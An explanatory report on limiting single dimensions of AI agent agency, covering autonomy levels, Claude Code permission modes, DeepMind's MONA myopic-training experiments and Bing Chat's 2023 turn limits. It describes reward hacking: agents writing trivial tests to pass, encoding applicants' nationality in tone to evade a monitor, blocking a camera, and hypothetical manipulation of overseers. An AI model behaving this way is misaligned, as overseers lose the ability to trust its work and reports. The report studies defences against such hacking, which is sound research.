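# Limiting single dimensions of AI agency in products: what each limit costs and whether it survives competition

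## What it means to limit one dimension of an AI system's agency

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions such as editing files, running programs, searching the web or filling in forms, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Developers decide how much of this an agent may do without a person, and that decision is partly separate from how well the agent does the work.

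Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a setting for how much it can do without the user's approval. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the program in Manual mode reads files freely but stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews the actions instead of the user. A third mode runs nearly everything without a prompt, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated containers and virtual machines. The underlying model can be the same in all three. Choosing Manual mode reduces how far the agent can get without a person, but doesn't change its skill or its tools. In this report, a cap is a deliberate limit on one such property, set below what the system could do.

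The case for limiting agents is that their mistakes take effect directly. A chatbot's bad code does damage only if somebody runs it, but an agent can run the code itself, as Staufer, Feng and colleagues point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). Limiting one property is attractive because it might preserve more of the product's usefulness than holding back the whole product. But much of the usefulness might still be lost, and the limit might not last once users find it tiresome and competitors do without it. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic stopped making Manual mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, a change it explained in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

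### Agency as a set of dimensions

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung proposes five dimensions of agency and treats a system's agency profile as a point in the space they define, rather than on the single scale that the terms "more agentic" and "less agentic" suggest.

Goal-directedness is the most basic dimension. A system has it, in a minimal sense, if there are states it aims for in many different situations and tries to maintain when something disturbs them. The test is whether describing the system this way helps predict what it will do, as it does for a chess program but not for a pocket calculator. Autonomy is the ability to function without anyone intentionally intervening. At the low end this means starting to act unprompted, which a chatbot waiting for a message does not do, and at the high end it means relying more on learning than on what the designer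 put in. Efficacy is direct impact on the world. A system has none if it only gives information to a person who then acts on it, and a little if it acts while a person supervises and corrects it. Planning is how far ahead a system can make decisions that depend on one another. Intentionality is acting for reasons, which Dung ties to having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them.

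On this account, "A has more agency than B" is literally true only if A scores at least as high as B on each of the five dimensions and higher on at least one. Many pairs of systems can't be ranked this way. But a capped agent ranks below an otherwise identical uncapped one, because the cap lowers at least one score and raises none.

Dung also argues that once a system is minimally goal-directed, the other four dimensions are conceptually independent, so any of them can be high while the rest are low. Capping one dimension relies on this independence, but the dimensions may still be linked in practice. Dung expects the capacity for long-range planning to correlate strongly with general intelligence. If the same training produces both, a developer who limits long-range planning may also get a less intelligent system.

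A product designer has a practical way to limit three of the five dimensions. Efficacy depends on which tools the agent gets. Autonomy depends on what may start the agent and where it must stop. Planning depends on the rewards used in training, how long a session runs, and what the system remembers afterwards. Dung gives the example of a chatbot that cannot carry knowledge from one dialogue into the next, which severely limits its planning over longer periods. Goal-directedness is much harder to reduce. The designer can change the goal but can hardly remove it, since a coding agent that does not steer towards working code is useless. No product has a setting for the fifth dimension, acting for reasons.

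Dung counts the three adjustable dimensions, along with goal-directedness, as relevant to whether an AI system could accumulate power against human interests, and leaves open whether intentionality is relevant too. If a system depends on people to start it or to carry out its actions, they can stop helping. Dung adds that this does not prove the system is safe, because it might deceive the people it depends on or find ways to depend on them less.

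Other researchers divide agency differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, group evaluation methods under five dimensions that only partly match Dung's. These include learning and "temporal coherence" (consistency of memory, context and intent). *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), a governance proposal, uses three: preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. Every list includes some form of autonomy, though the names differ. Which list is right matters little for judging a particular cap, as long as one can say which property the cap lowered.

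A harder problem is that real systems can score high on one dimension of agency and low on another. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* applies eight dimensions to a video recommender trained to maximise watch time. The recommender scores high on goal-directedness but only low to moderate on autonomy, because it acts only in response to users. Crook argues that this combination is itself a source of risk, because people don't recognise that the system pursues a goal and so don't guard against it. A cap on autonomy would have missed this problem, since the recommender was harmful despite its low autonomy.

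### Autonomy as a design choice

Autonomy has the most developed scales, many of them modelled on the levels of driving automation. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement, and they base five levels on the user's role. To keep everything else fixed, they imagine an agent with the same model and tools at every level (navigating a computer's interface, browsing the web, running code and writing documents). The user's request is also the same each time, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

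| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research; the agent suggests search queries, summarises reports and completes code | The whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work | Taking over any part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, returning for preferences and expert advice | Pausing the agent and requesting changes, without taking over |
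| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approving or refusing those steps |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Reading the logs and pressing an emergency off-switch |

Since the same agent can sit in any row, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a decision a developer makes, separable from capability and from the environment the agent works in. They keep it apart from tools as well. An agent that can only use a calculator, but runs all day in the background without supervision, has high autonomy and little power to do anything; an agent with many tools that keeps consulting its user is the other way round. (They reserve the word "agency" for that second property, which is narrower than Dung's usage. Dung's efficacy straddles the two, because both a missing tool and a required approval reduce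 what a system can do by itself.)

Claude Code's documentation makes the same distinction. The permission mode determines whether the program asks before an action, and the sandbox enforces limits on what the action can reach once it runs. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether anyone can undo an action, such as deleting a database, depends on the action and how hard it is to roll back, not on who authorised it.

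*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the oil company ExxonMobil, treats an agent's capability as an upper bound on its autonomy. A reviewer first assesses what the agent can do, then picks a permitted level at or below that. Zheng and colleagues compare this to a workplace, where an employee may be able to do a job and still need a signature first. ExxonMobil rated a data engineering agent highly for capability but deliberately held it to a lower level of autonomy. On this view, a developer can always hold back a capable agent but cannot make a weak one competent by removing approval prompts. Feng and colleagues would reply that a weak agent can run unattended if its task is simple enough. Zheng and colleagues also allow a less capable system more freedom within a tight scope, so the bound is better read as relative to the task.

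The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy blurs the distinction further. An evaluator sets a success threshold, runs the agent with no help, and then adds user involvement round by round until the agent passes. The level of involvement at that point determines the autonomy level. An agent that fails without help because it is not good enough therefore gets a low rating, just like one designed to stop and consult the user. Studies of caps have to separate the two, because only the second agent has lost anything to a cap.

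Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, object to one-dimensional scales because autonomy itself has several dimensions. A robot may manage by itself on an orderly factory floor but fail in a crowded public place, or navigate alone but depend on people for its goals. The objection seems right, and it means that a level number is not very informative without the task and the setting. The levels are still useful for tasks such as screening products. Staufer and colleagues used a minimum of level 2 as one of the criteria for narrowing 95 candidate agents to the 30 products in their index.

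### Four kinds of cap

Developers have put caps on the three adjustable dimensions in four main ways.

Planning can be limited by shortening the training horizon, which is how far into the future the rewards used in training lie. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from numerical rewards, usually with the aim of maximising a sum of present and future rewards such as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A system trained on this sum learns to give up reward now for more reward later. With γ at zero, only the immediate reward counts, so training no longer reinforces an action for the later rewards it makes possible. Training that reinforces actions only by immediate or near-term reward is called myopic training.

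Limiting session length also restricts planning and how long the system runs, but it does so from outside the model. The conversation ends after a fixed number of turns, and the next one starts empty. A user can get around this by pasting the old conversation into the new one, which is one reason to examine how a cap is enforced as well as what limit it sets.

Restricting an agent's tools lowers its efficacy, for example by denying it web access or letting it write to only one folder. Mandatory check-ins lower its autonomy by making it stop until a person approves. Tightening one of these limits can make it possible to loosen the other. Anthropic offers a set-up in which a sandbox confines the agent's commands, so they run with fewer approval prompts.

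It matters a great deal who can remove a limit. If the limit is built in through training, users cannot turn it off, and the developer has to retrain the model to remove it. Users can change a default setting themselves, and in Claude Code this takes one keyboard shortcut. An external rule, such as a law or a licence condition, binds the developer as well as its customers.

Real products mix defaults and rules. An organisation can start all its staff in Manual mode and let them switch to auto mode, or it can remove auto mode. For the individual programmer, the first setting is a default and the second is a rule, though Anthropic's software is the same in both cases. Some prompts remain in every mode, because no mode automatically approves a command that deletes certain critical paths.

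### What a cap costs

The usefulness cost of a cap is the share of value that a user loses because of it:

usefulness cost = 1 − (value with the cap ÷ value without the cap)

Suppose a coding agent finishes 40 tasks a week when it runs alone, but only 34 with mandatory check-ins, because it sits idle whenever its user is in a meeting. The loss in usefulness is 1 − 34/40, or 15%. If 8 of the 40 unattended tasks turn out to be wrong and worthless, against 1 of the 34 supervised ones, the agent completes 32 tasks correctly alone and 33 with check-ins. The loss is then 1 − 33/32, or about −3%, which means the check-ins make the agent slightly more useful. The result depends on how a developer measures value, and one who counts only speed will conclude that check-ins make the agent less useful.

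The formula is close to what the AI safety researcher Jan Leike, in the post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, calls a performance tax, which is the drop in a model's performance from Z to Z′ after work to make it safer. Leike also suggests measuring the tax by the extra computing needed to get back from Z′ to Z. If making up the loss means the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Measuring this way can rank caps quite differently, because some losses take little extra computing to recover, while a missing tool may be impossible to make up for with any amount.

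Competitiveness cost is what the developer loses to rivals: customers, revenue or position. Suppose the company in the example has 1,000 customers. If every rival imposes the same check-ins, the company may lose none. If one rival drops the check-ins and 200 customers leave, the company has lost a fifth of its customers. The usefulness cost is 15% in both cases. Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can switch easily, as they can with models rented through a programming interface. The post's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though Leike grants that the products also differed in other ways. The usefulness cost remains even under a monopoly, because a worse product is worth less to the people who buy it.

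A cap is binding if users or the system would otherwise exceed it. A limit of 30 turns, for example, is not binding for users whose longest conversation is 20 turns. Only a binding cap can make a product less useful or protect anyone, so a developer who reports that a limit did not reduce usefulness should also report how often users or the system reached it.

Requiring an agent to check in with its user can slow the work while blocking few of the agent's actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though every prompt holds up the work. Most of the approved commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. But when users approve by reflex, they accept the delays of level 4 and get little more protection than at level 5. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that could earn money by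 itself except that the user must click once to approve. If the user will simply click, the agent poses much the same risks as one that needs no approval.

These questions apply to any cap, whether in a chatbot or a car. What did the developer limit, and what did it leave alone? Did it enforce the limit through training, through a boundary in the software, or by relying on a person to pay attention? What did users lose in tasks, output or time, and what harm did the limit prevent? What became of the cap, and why? If it has disappeared, the developer may have dropped it because of competition, but may also have found a better safeguard or decided that the cap never did much good.

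## Training on short horizons: DeepMind's MONA experiments

A developer can make a system plan less far ahead by changing the rewards that train it, but a model that never learned to work towards distant rewards might be bad at any long task. The main experiments on this come from Google DeepMind. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (January 2025) proposed a way to shorten the horizon while keeping the agent useful, and tried it in three small environments.

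Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designer did not want. When developers notice reward hacking, they usually change the reward so that it no longer encourages the behaviour. But Farquhar and colleagues expect developers to notice it less and less as agents find strategies that no human understands.

### From ordinary training to MONA

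Reinforcement learning changes an agent's policy (the rule it uses to choose each action) so that the agent collects more reward. Ordinary training counts later rewards, discounted by a factor γ, as well as the immediate one, so the agent can learn an action that earns nothing itself but makes a large reward possible ten steps later. A coding agent can learn this way to reproduce a bug before trying to fix it, or to disable the test that would have caught its mistake.

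Myopic training on immediate reward alone prevents an agent from learning either lesson. It makes many tasks impossible to learn, because most useful actions bring no immediate reward.

MONA keeps the short horizon but gets foresight from somewhere else. An overseer, who could be a person or another model, estimates how much the action will help with the rest of the task, and the agent receives this estimate as an extra immediate reward. It then maximises

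rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the ordinary reward for the action and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. The overseer has to make the estimate without seeing what the action led to. So the agent can still learn long plans, provided that each step looks sensible in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step if at least two of its steps are necessary for the high reward and neither is enough alone. Suppose an agent first weakens a check on its work and then hands in something that only the weakened check would pass. Ordinary training credits the first action with the reward for the second, so the agent learns both. Under MONA, the first action earns only its own immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick, training will favour an honest first step as long as weakening the check looks less useful to the overseer.

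The paper also uses causal diagrams to prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward in the task, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the state, reward and approval that directly follow its action. MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, in which the agent gains by making one action look better than it is, as when a chatbot flatters a user to get a good rating. Farquhar and colleagues argue that these hacks are usually easier to catch than multi-step ones, and they recommend combining MONA with better oversight.

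The designer chooses how long a step lasts. David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, said on the podcast AXRP that he would choose the longest step in which the model could not do catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from (Filan, 2025). An agent that now works for a day before anyone evaluates the result might instead work for an hour before the overseer judges whether its approach is good.

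### Camera Dropbox in numbers

The simplest of the three environments is a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, the episode continues after the first box goes in, and the agent can push in the second one too.

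Suppose that pushing one box straight in takes 6 steps, and that blocking the camera and then pushing in both boxes takes 16. The totals are

- intended behaviour: 1 − 6 × 0.01 = 0.94
- blocking the camera: 2 − 16 × 0.01 = 1.84

The exact step counts hardly matter. The reward for a second box offsets 100 steps of penalty, and no episode is that long, so an agent optimizing over the full horizon gets more reward from the hack whenever it has time to complete it.

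With a horizon of one, blocking the camera gives a reward of −0.01, the same as every other move that doesn't put a box in the hole. The agent therefore has no incentive to block the camera, but it also has no incentive to push a box towards the hole until the last push. The approval reward breaks this tie. Farquhar and colleagues calculated it as the total reward that a policy doing the task as intended would still collect from the new position. A move that leaves a box 4 steps from the hole gets an approval of 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, while a detour to the camera that leaves the nearest box 8 steps away gets 0.92. The agent does what the designer wanted by choosing the move with the higher approval.

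Agents with a horizon of one did not learn to block the camera, while agents with longer horizons blocked it more often as the horizon grew. When the team added random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, agents with some horizons performed well without hacking. Without approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all.

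To test whether MONA works only because the agent never happens to try the hack, the team started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA removed the behavior in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. In another variant, blocking the camera required two or three boxes, so the hack took longer to set up and the team could allow a longer horizon before it appeared. A designer in the real world won't know how long the shortest hack is and will have to guess low.

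A longer horizon usually means more reward and more hacking, but this is not guaranteed. The MONA paper includes a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends with 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead ends with −91.

### Coding and loan decisions

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from Google, on two-step tasks. The ordinary and MONA agents received the same rewards and differed only in whether the second step's reward also reinforced the first step. The first step's reward served as the overseer's approval, though in both tasks it was a rather poor forecast of later results.

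In the coding task, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a solution. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but it was not told to check that they covered the whole problem. The reward for the solution was the share of the agent's tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model was already good at such problems, so the prompt told it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

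After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to make its tests trivial. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its solution returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The MONA agent's solution sorted the list. Over ten training runs with each method, MONA agents scored lower on the measured reward and higher on a set of good tests that the agents never saw.

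Filan wasn't convinced that the short horizon fully explained this. Trivial tests are still correct, so on a strict reading they should earn full marks in the first step under MONA too. Lindner thought the scoring model probably gave thorough tests higher scores without being told to, and said the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner defended the set-up as realistic because a human reviewer would also find ten identical tests odd. That seems fair, but it means the result depends on an overseer that at least slightly favours honest work. The agents also sometimes wrote a special case for each test instead of solving the problem, a single-step hack that the team relied on the length penalty to discourage.

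In the loan task, the agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The team built the data so that cheating by using nationality would raise the score. The correct answer was to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one, so nationality gave the right answer 100% of the time, whereas judging by whether income exceeded expenses gave it 70% of the time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1. The best possible score without nationality was therefore 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, against 1 for perfect cheating.

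The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 while the monitor detected almost nothing. It had learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. For one applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary praised her finances when the application listed her as Welsh, but stressed how little money she had left when it listed her as English. When the team changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 before the change and about the same after it.

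In one experiment, the team mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The monitor may therefore have caused less of the secrecy than the main result suggests.

The team also tried a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The team expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude by taking turns winning at low prices. The agents explored this strategy but never settled on it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

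All of these tasks are artificial. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but didn't achieve them, partly because language-model agents at the time were too weak to learn much from this kind of training.

### What the short horizon costs

Whether MONA makes an agent less useful depends on how good the reward was. In the coding task, the MONA agent wrote better programs, so it was more useful. In the loan task, the effect depends on what the lender values. A lender who only counts correct predictions gets 70% accuracy from the MONA agent and could get up to 100% from one that cheats, which would make the MONA agent up to 30% less useful. But if the lender must not use nationality, it can't use the cheating agent at all.

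Farquhar and colleagues use an example from Go to show how MONA can reduce performance. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its Move 37 in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strategy that wins is good even if nobody understands it. An overseer who couldn't see the point of Move 37 would not have approved of it, so a program trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it.

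Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this overstated the loss in performance. Lee Sedol took the move seriously as soon as he saw it, and commentators began to understand it once it was played. Some of the opening moves that Go programs discovered are harder for people to accept, but even these often make sense after looking about ten moves ahead, in a game of about 200. Filan suggested training a Go program with approval from a good amateur and measuring how far it could surpass that player. This would measure the loss in a case where the reward is sound. Lindner liked the idea, but DeepMind had no plans to run the experiment.

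In theory, if the approval reflects perfect foresight, MONA finds the best possible policy. If the approval reflects how well a human expert would do from each position, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, but an ordinary agent will typically collect more reward than the expert would. The value of MONA therefore depends on how much better people are at judging plans than at making them. Lindner is optimistic about this for research, where an adviser can often recognise a great proposal that they couldn't have come up with.

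MONA also takes effort to apply. Training may use slightly less compute than usual, but Lindner expects the resources needed to produce the approval to outweigh this saving. A person or model has to judge the intermediate steps of a task, even though its final result might be easy to check.

### Where the approval comes from

The approval in Camera Dropbox was unrealistically good, since the team calculated it from a policy that already solved the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with approval learned by two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack, and the agent's reward was the first probability minus the second. For comparison, Heath took the rates for ordinary training and for perfect approval from data DeepMind had released.

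| Training | Episodes with hacking | Episodes with intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1 million |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% | about 1 million |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

With perfect approval, the agent did the intended thing 99.9% of the time, about thirteen times as often as under ordinary training. With learned approval, that rate fell by 88%, to 11.9%. But Heath's runs were very short, at most 3,072 steps, and most settings had only one run. The agent may not have had time to learn, and an agent that fails at nearly everything can't hack either. Heath acknowledges this and adds that longer training could bring back the missing performance or the hacking. So the 11.9% is a weak estimate of how much performance is lost under imperfect oversight, but it does show that the 99.9% depends on a perfect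 overseer, which no real project has.

More accurate forecasts can make approval less safe, however. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways for the overseer to decide how much to approve of an action. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task, which rules out any plan the overseer could not carry out. They expect developers will often do better if the overseer predicts how useful the action will be when the agent continues the task. They also consider prediction markets, which might forecast better but could go wrong in the loan task. Traders might notice the hidden nationality cue and correctly predict a high score, leading the overseer to approve of the cheating unknowingly. In the least safe, the overseer runs the whole task in the real environment and uses the actual result, which is ordinary training again.

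The team tested one of the riskier ways to generate approval on the loan task. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it make the loan decision, and used the result as approval, rather than asking a model to judge the summary. Although the horizon was still one step, the agent again learned to hack, writing summaries whose tone pushed the frozen model towards the right answer. A short horizon alone therefore doesn't prevent hacking if information about outcomes gets into the approval.

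### Ngo's objections

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against myopic training in 2020. His first objection is that it makes the overseer's job much harder. If an agent sends an email, the overseer in ordinary training can wait for the reply and reward the agent based on it. In myopic training, the overseer has to decide immediately whether the email was a good idea, and more generally has to understand in advance every method the agent might usefully learn. On this view, the overseer needs to be more intelligent than the agent. The MONA researchers reply that judging is easier than doing, so an overseer can train an agent that performs better than the overseer does. They accept that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate.

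A second objection is that myopic training need not produce a system that thinks only about the short term. If approval depends on long-term consequences, the agent does best by working out those consequences for itself. Ngo supports this with some algebra. Let M(s, a) be the approval for taking action a in state s. Then ordinary training with the reward

M(s, a) − γ × (highest approval available in the next state)

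favours exactly the same policy as myopic training on M. So anything that a developer can achieve with approval, a suitable ordinary reward could achieve too.

The algebra is right but not very informative. In Camera Dropbox, an ordinary reward that penalized the second box would also have stopped the hack, but MONA is for cases where the designer doesn't know to penalize it. The argument for MONA is that small errors in approval tend to do less harm than small errors in an ordinary reward, because MONA's training doesn't search through long sequences of actions for ways to exploit those errors.

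The part about thinking is harder to answer, and Farquhar and colleagues largely concede it. They claim only that MONA removes an incentive to learn multi-step hacks, and note that a model could still pursue them because of a character it acquired in some other way. *Open Problems with Myopia* makes the same distinction between myopic training and myopic cognition, and warns that limiting a system's concern to a short time doesn't rule out deception. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who studies whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, thinks that training on short episodes designed to produce long-term planning makes long-term goals more likely. MONA with a good overseer fits that description fairly well. It limits what training rewards, which may or may not limit how far ahead the finished system plans.

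Ngo's third objection is that the agent can manipulate the overseer's forecast. For example, an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time might plan to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book, finds the imagined propaganda persuasive, and approves the paragraph. If the overseer can't imagine the book in that much detail, it also can't teach the agent to write books that depend on such detail.

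When Filan raised this example, Lindner agreed that a manipulative policy could be optimal even under MONA, but said the agent is unlikely to learn it, because training moves by small improvements and the early steps of a strange plan usually look bad. Filan then described an agent whose chemicals make the overseer slightly woozy and more generous, so that each small step towards a stronger drug does look good. Lindner had no reply to that story but considered such cases rare, because the overseer must foresee the high reward but not the bad way of getting it. An overseer who foresees neither has no reason to reward the plan, and would reject it after foreseeing both.

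The frozen model in the loan experiment shows that this dangerous middle position exists, but no experiment has shown how often it occurs when a human oversees a capable agent. Ngo's dilemma seems strongest for the most ambitious uses, where the overseer needs very detailed forecasts to train a competitive agent.

### How developers train agents in practice

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the AI systems of 2025. They judged that people could still detect and patch most hacks before serious harm occurred, and recommended improving monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them. Training an agent over a full horizon against a weak monitor can teach it to evade the monitor, as the loan experiment showed. They compared this to breeding resistant bacteria with weak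 antibiotics. They also expected MONA to become more important as agents improved, especially if models became able to copy themselves.

Developers who train chatbots on human ratings typically optimise one response at a time, so this common form of training already has a short horizon. Lindner described it as "kind of MONA already". Coding agents, by contrast, take many actions before anyone can tell whether they succeeded.

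Developers of these agents mostly reward the result of the whole task. OpenAI (2025) trained codex-1, the model behind the first version of its Codex coding agent, with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks, so that it would keep running tests until they passed. OpenAI did not publish the exact reward, but passing tests at the end of a series of edits is a long-horizon goal. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a model for scientific work that receives one final reward for the outcome of a task. Feedback on the intermediate steps only affects which of them get credit. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) says outcome rewards are appealing because labels for final results are relatively easy to collect.

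These developers run into the expected hacks. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), some of the coding agent's attempts passed the tests by hard-coding answers or bypassing the mechanism they were supposed to use. The Intern-S2-Preview team deleted the history of the code repositories it used for training so that the agent couldn't look up the correct fix. Patches like this address problems that people have noticed or anticipated. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says that outcome-only rewards leave the intermediate steps unconstrained, and lists MONA among the possible remedies. But no laboratory appears to have reported using MONA to train a product.

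Developers have a reason unrelated to safety to reward intermediate steps. The longer a task is, the harder it is to tell from a single reward at the end which actions helped. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, calls this the field's central technical problem. But step-level rewards don't cap the agent's horizon. Developers usually add them up over the whole task, so the agent can still learn to sacrifice reward now for more later. The ordinary agents in DeepMind's experiments still learned to hack their rewards, even though they were rewarded at each step.

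Step-level rewards can also cause problems of their own. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports on a video-editing agent that earned extra reward for good intermediate behaviour. After 30 training updates, this extra reward kept rising while the score for the finished work fell, perhaps because the agent used up its limited number of actions on behaviour that looked good. When the researchers phased out the extra reward between updates 20 and 30, the average score was 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from rewarding only the outcome. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that, in general, step rewards are harmless only if the actions with the highest total step reward also lead to the best final outcome. A score based only on the latest step can easily fail to meet this condition. MONA carries a similar risk, since an overseer who misjudges the steps will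 train an agent to satisfy the misjudgement.

Another option is to keep the long horizon and make the final reward stricter. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested rewarding a correct answer only if every reasoning step is also correct. This requires verifying each step, which is possible for artificial reasoning problems but much harder for an agent working in a company's codebase.

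The closest thing to a market test of reward horizons is an older live experiment on YouTube, described in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019). The existing system ranked videos on the site's home page by their predicted immediate engagement. For three weeks, a small share of users got a version that also counted predicted engagement on later visits, with the same network design and input data. This version produced a consistent and statistically significant increase in engagement time per session. In one of the paper's simulations, the short-horizon ranker reached an average engagement of 163.6, about 2.4% below the 167.6 of the best long-horizon method. Random recommendations scored 159.9, so the short-horizon ranker achieved about half of the best method's improvement over random.

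The YouTube experiment suggests what a company might give up by keeping a short horizon while its rivals drop theirs, although YouTube's short horizon was not a safety measure and did not include an overseer's approval. It is less clear whether viewers lost anything, because watch time is only a proxy for what they want. Heath suggests MONA might be useful for recommendation, since a system that maximises engagement over many visits can gradually change people's tastes to make them easier to engage. The overseer would then have to judge whether a video was good for the viewer, which is much harder to measure than watch time.

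## Limiting the length of a conversation: Bing Chat in 2023

A developer can also limit how long a system runs without retraining it, by ending the conversation. Microsoft did this in February 2023 with Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine. Unlike myopic training, which changes what a model learns, this limit only took away the model's record of the conversation.

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group of testers in early February 2023. It ran on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and searched the web to answer questions. At first, people could chat for as long as they liked. On 15 February, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that 71% of testers had given the answers a thumbs up and that a few chats had lasted two hours. Microsoft hadn't fully foreseen that people would use the chatbot for entertainment, and it had found that replies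 could go wrong in chats of 15 or more questions.

### Why long chats went wrong

In these long chats, Bing repeated itself, and users could provoke it into a tone that Microsoft hadn't intended. It told one user that it felt "betrayed and angry" when they turned out to be a journalist, according to Fortune (2023). Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* (2023) describes Bing calling another user "unreasonable and stubborn" for correcting it. Comeau (2023), in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*, recalls asking Bing what it had learned about him. Bing brought up a change to the iPhone 14, which he had never mentioned, and then said it had confused him with another user.

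The way Bing produced its replies helps explain why long conversations could go wrong. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), each time a user wrote a message, Bing sent the model that message, the recent conversation, the top search results and a standing set of instructions. The model had no other memory of the chat. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* explains that as a conversation grew, the model had more old questions and answers to sort through, and it sometimes couldn't tell its own answers from search results or from the user's questions. The model also tended to match the tone of what it was given, so one hostile exchange made another more likely.

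On 17 February, Microsoft limited chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question from the user plus Bing's reply. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic after the fifth turn, and the user clicked a broom icon to clear the conversation. Clearing it removed the confusing material and the hostile tone.

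The daily limit, by contrast, restricted total use. It did nothing to stop a chat from going wrong, since a user could have ten fresh sessions of five turns each.

### Who needed more than five turns

Microsoft said the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. A few days later, a spokesperson told Comeau that 90% of sessions had fewer than 15 messages and less than 1% had 55 or more.

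These figures suggest that the limit did little harm, but they also imply that it constrained a sizeable minority of sessions. Microsoft didn't say whether "messages" meant only the user's questions or Bing's replies as well. Fifteen messages would be 15 turns if only questions counted, and seven or eight if replies did too. Either way, about a tenth of sessions went past five turns, and probably more, because sessions of 10 to 14 messages could also exceed the limit. The spokesperson's figure also included several days when the limit was already in force and nobody could have a long chat.

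The limit could affect a larger share of people than of sessions. If each session independently had a 10% chance of being long, someone who had ten sessions would have a 65% chance of at least one long session (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The true figure is probably lower because the same people tend to have the long chats, but those people then lose more to the limit.

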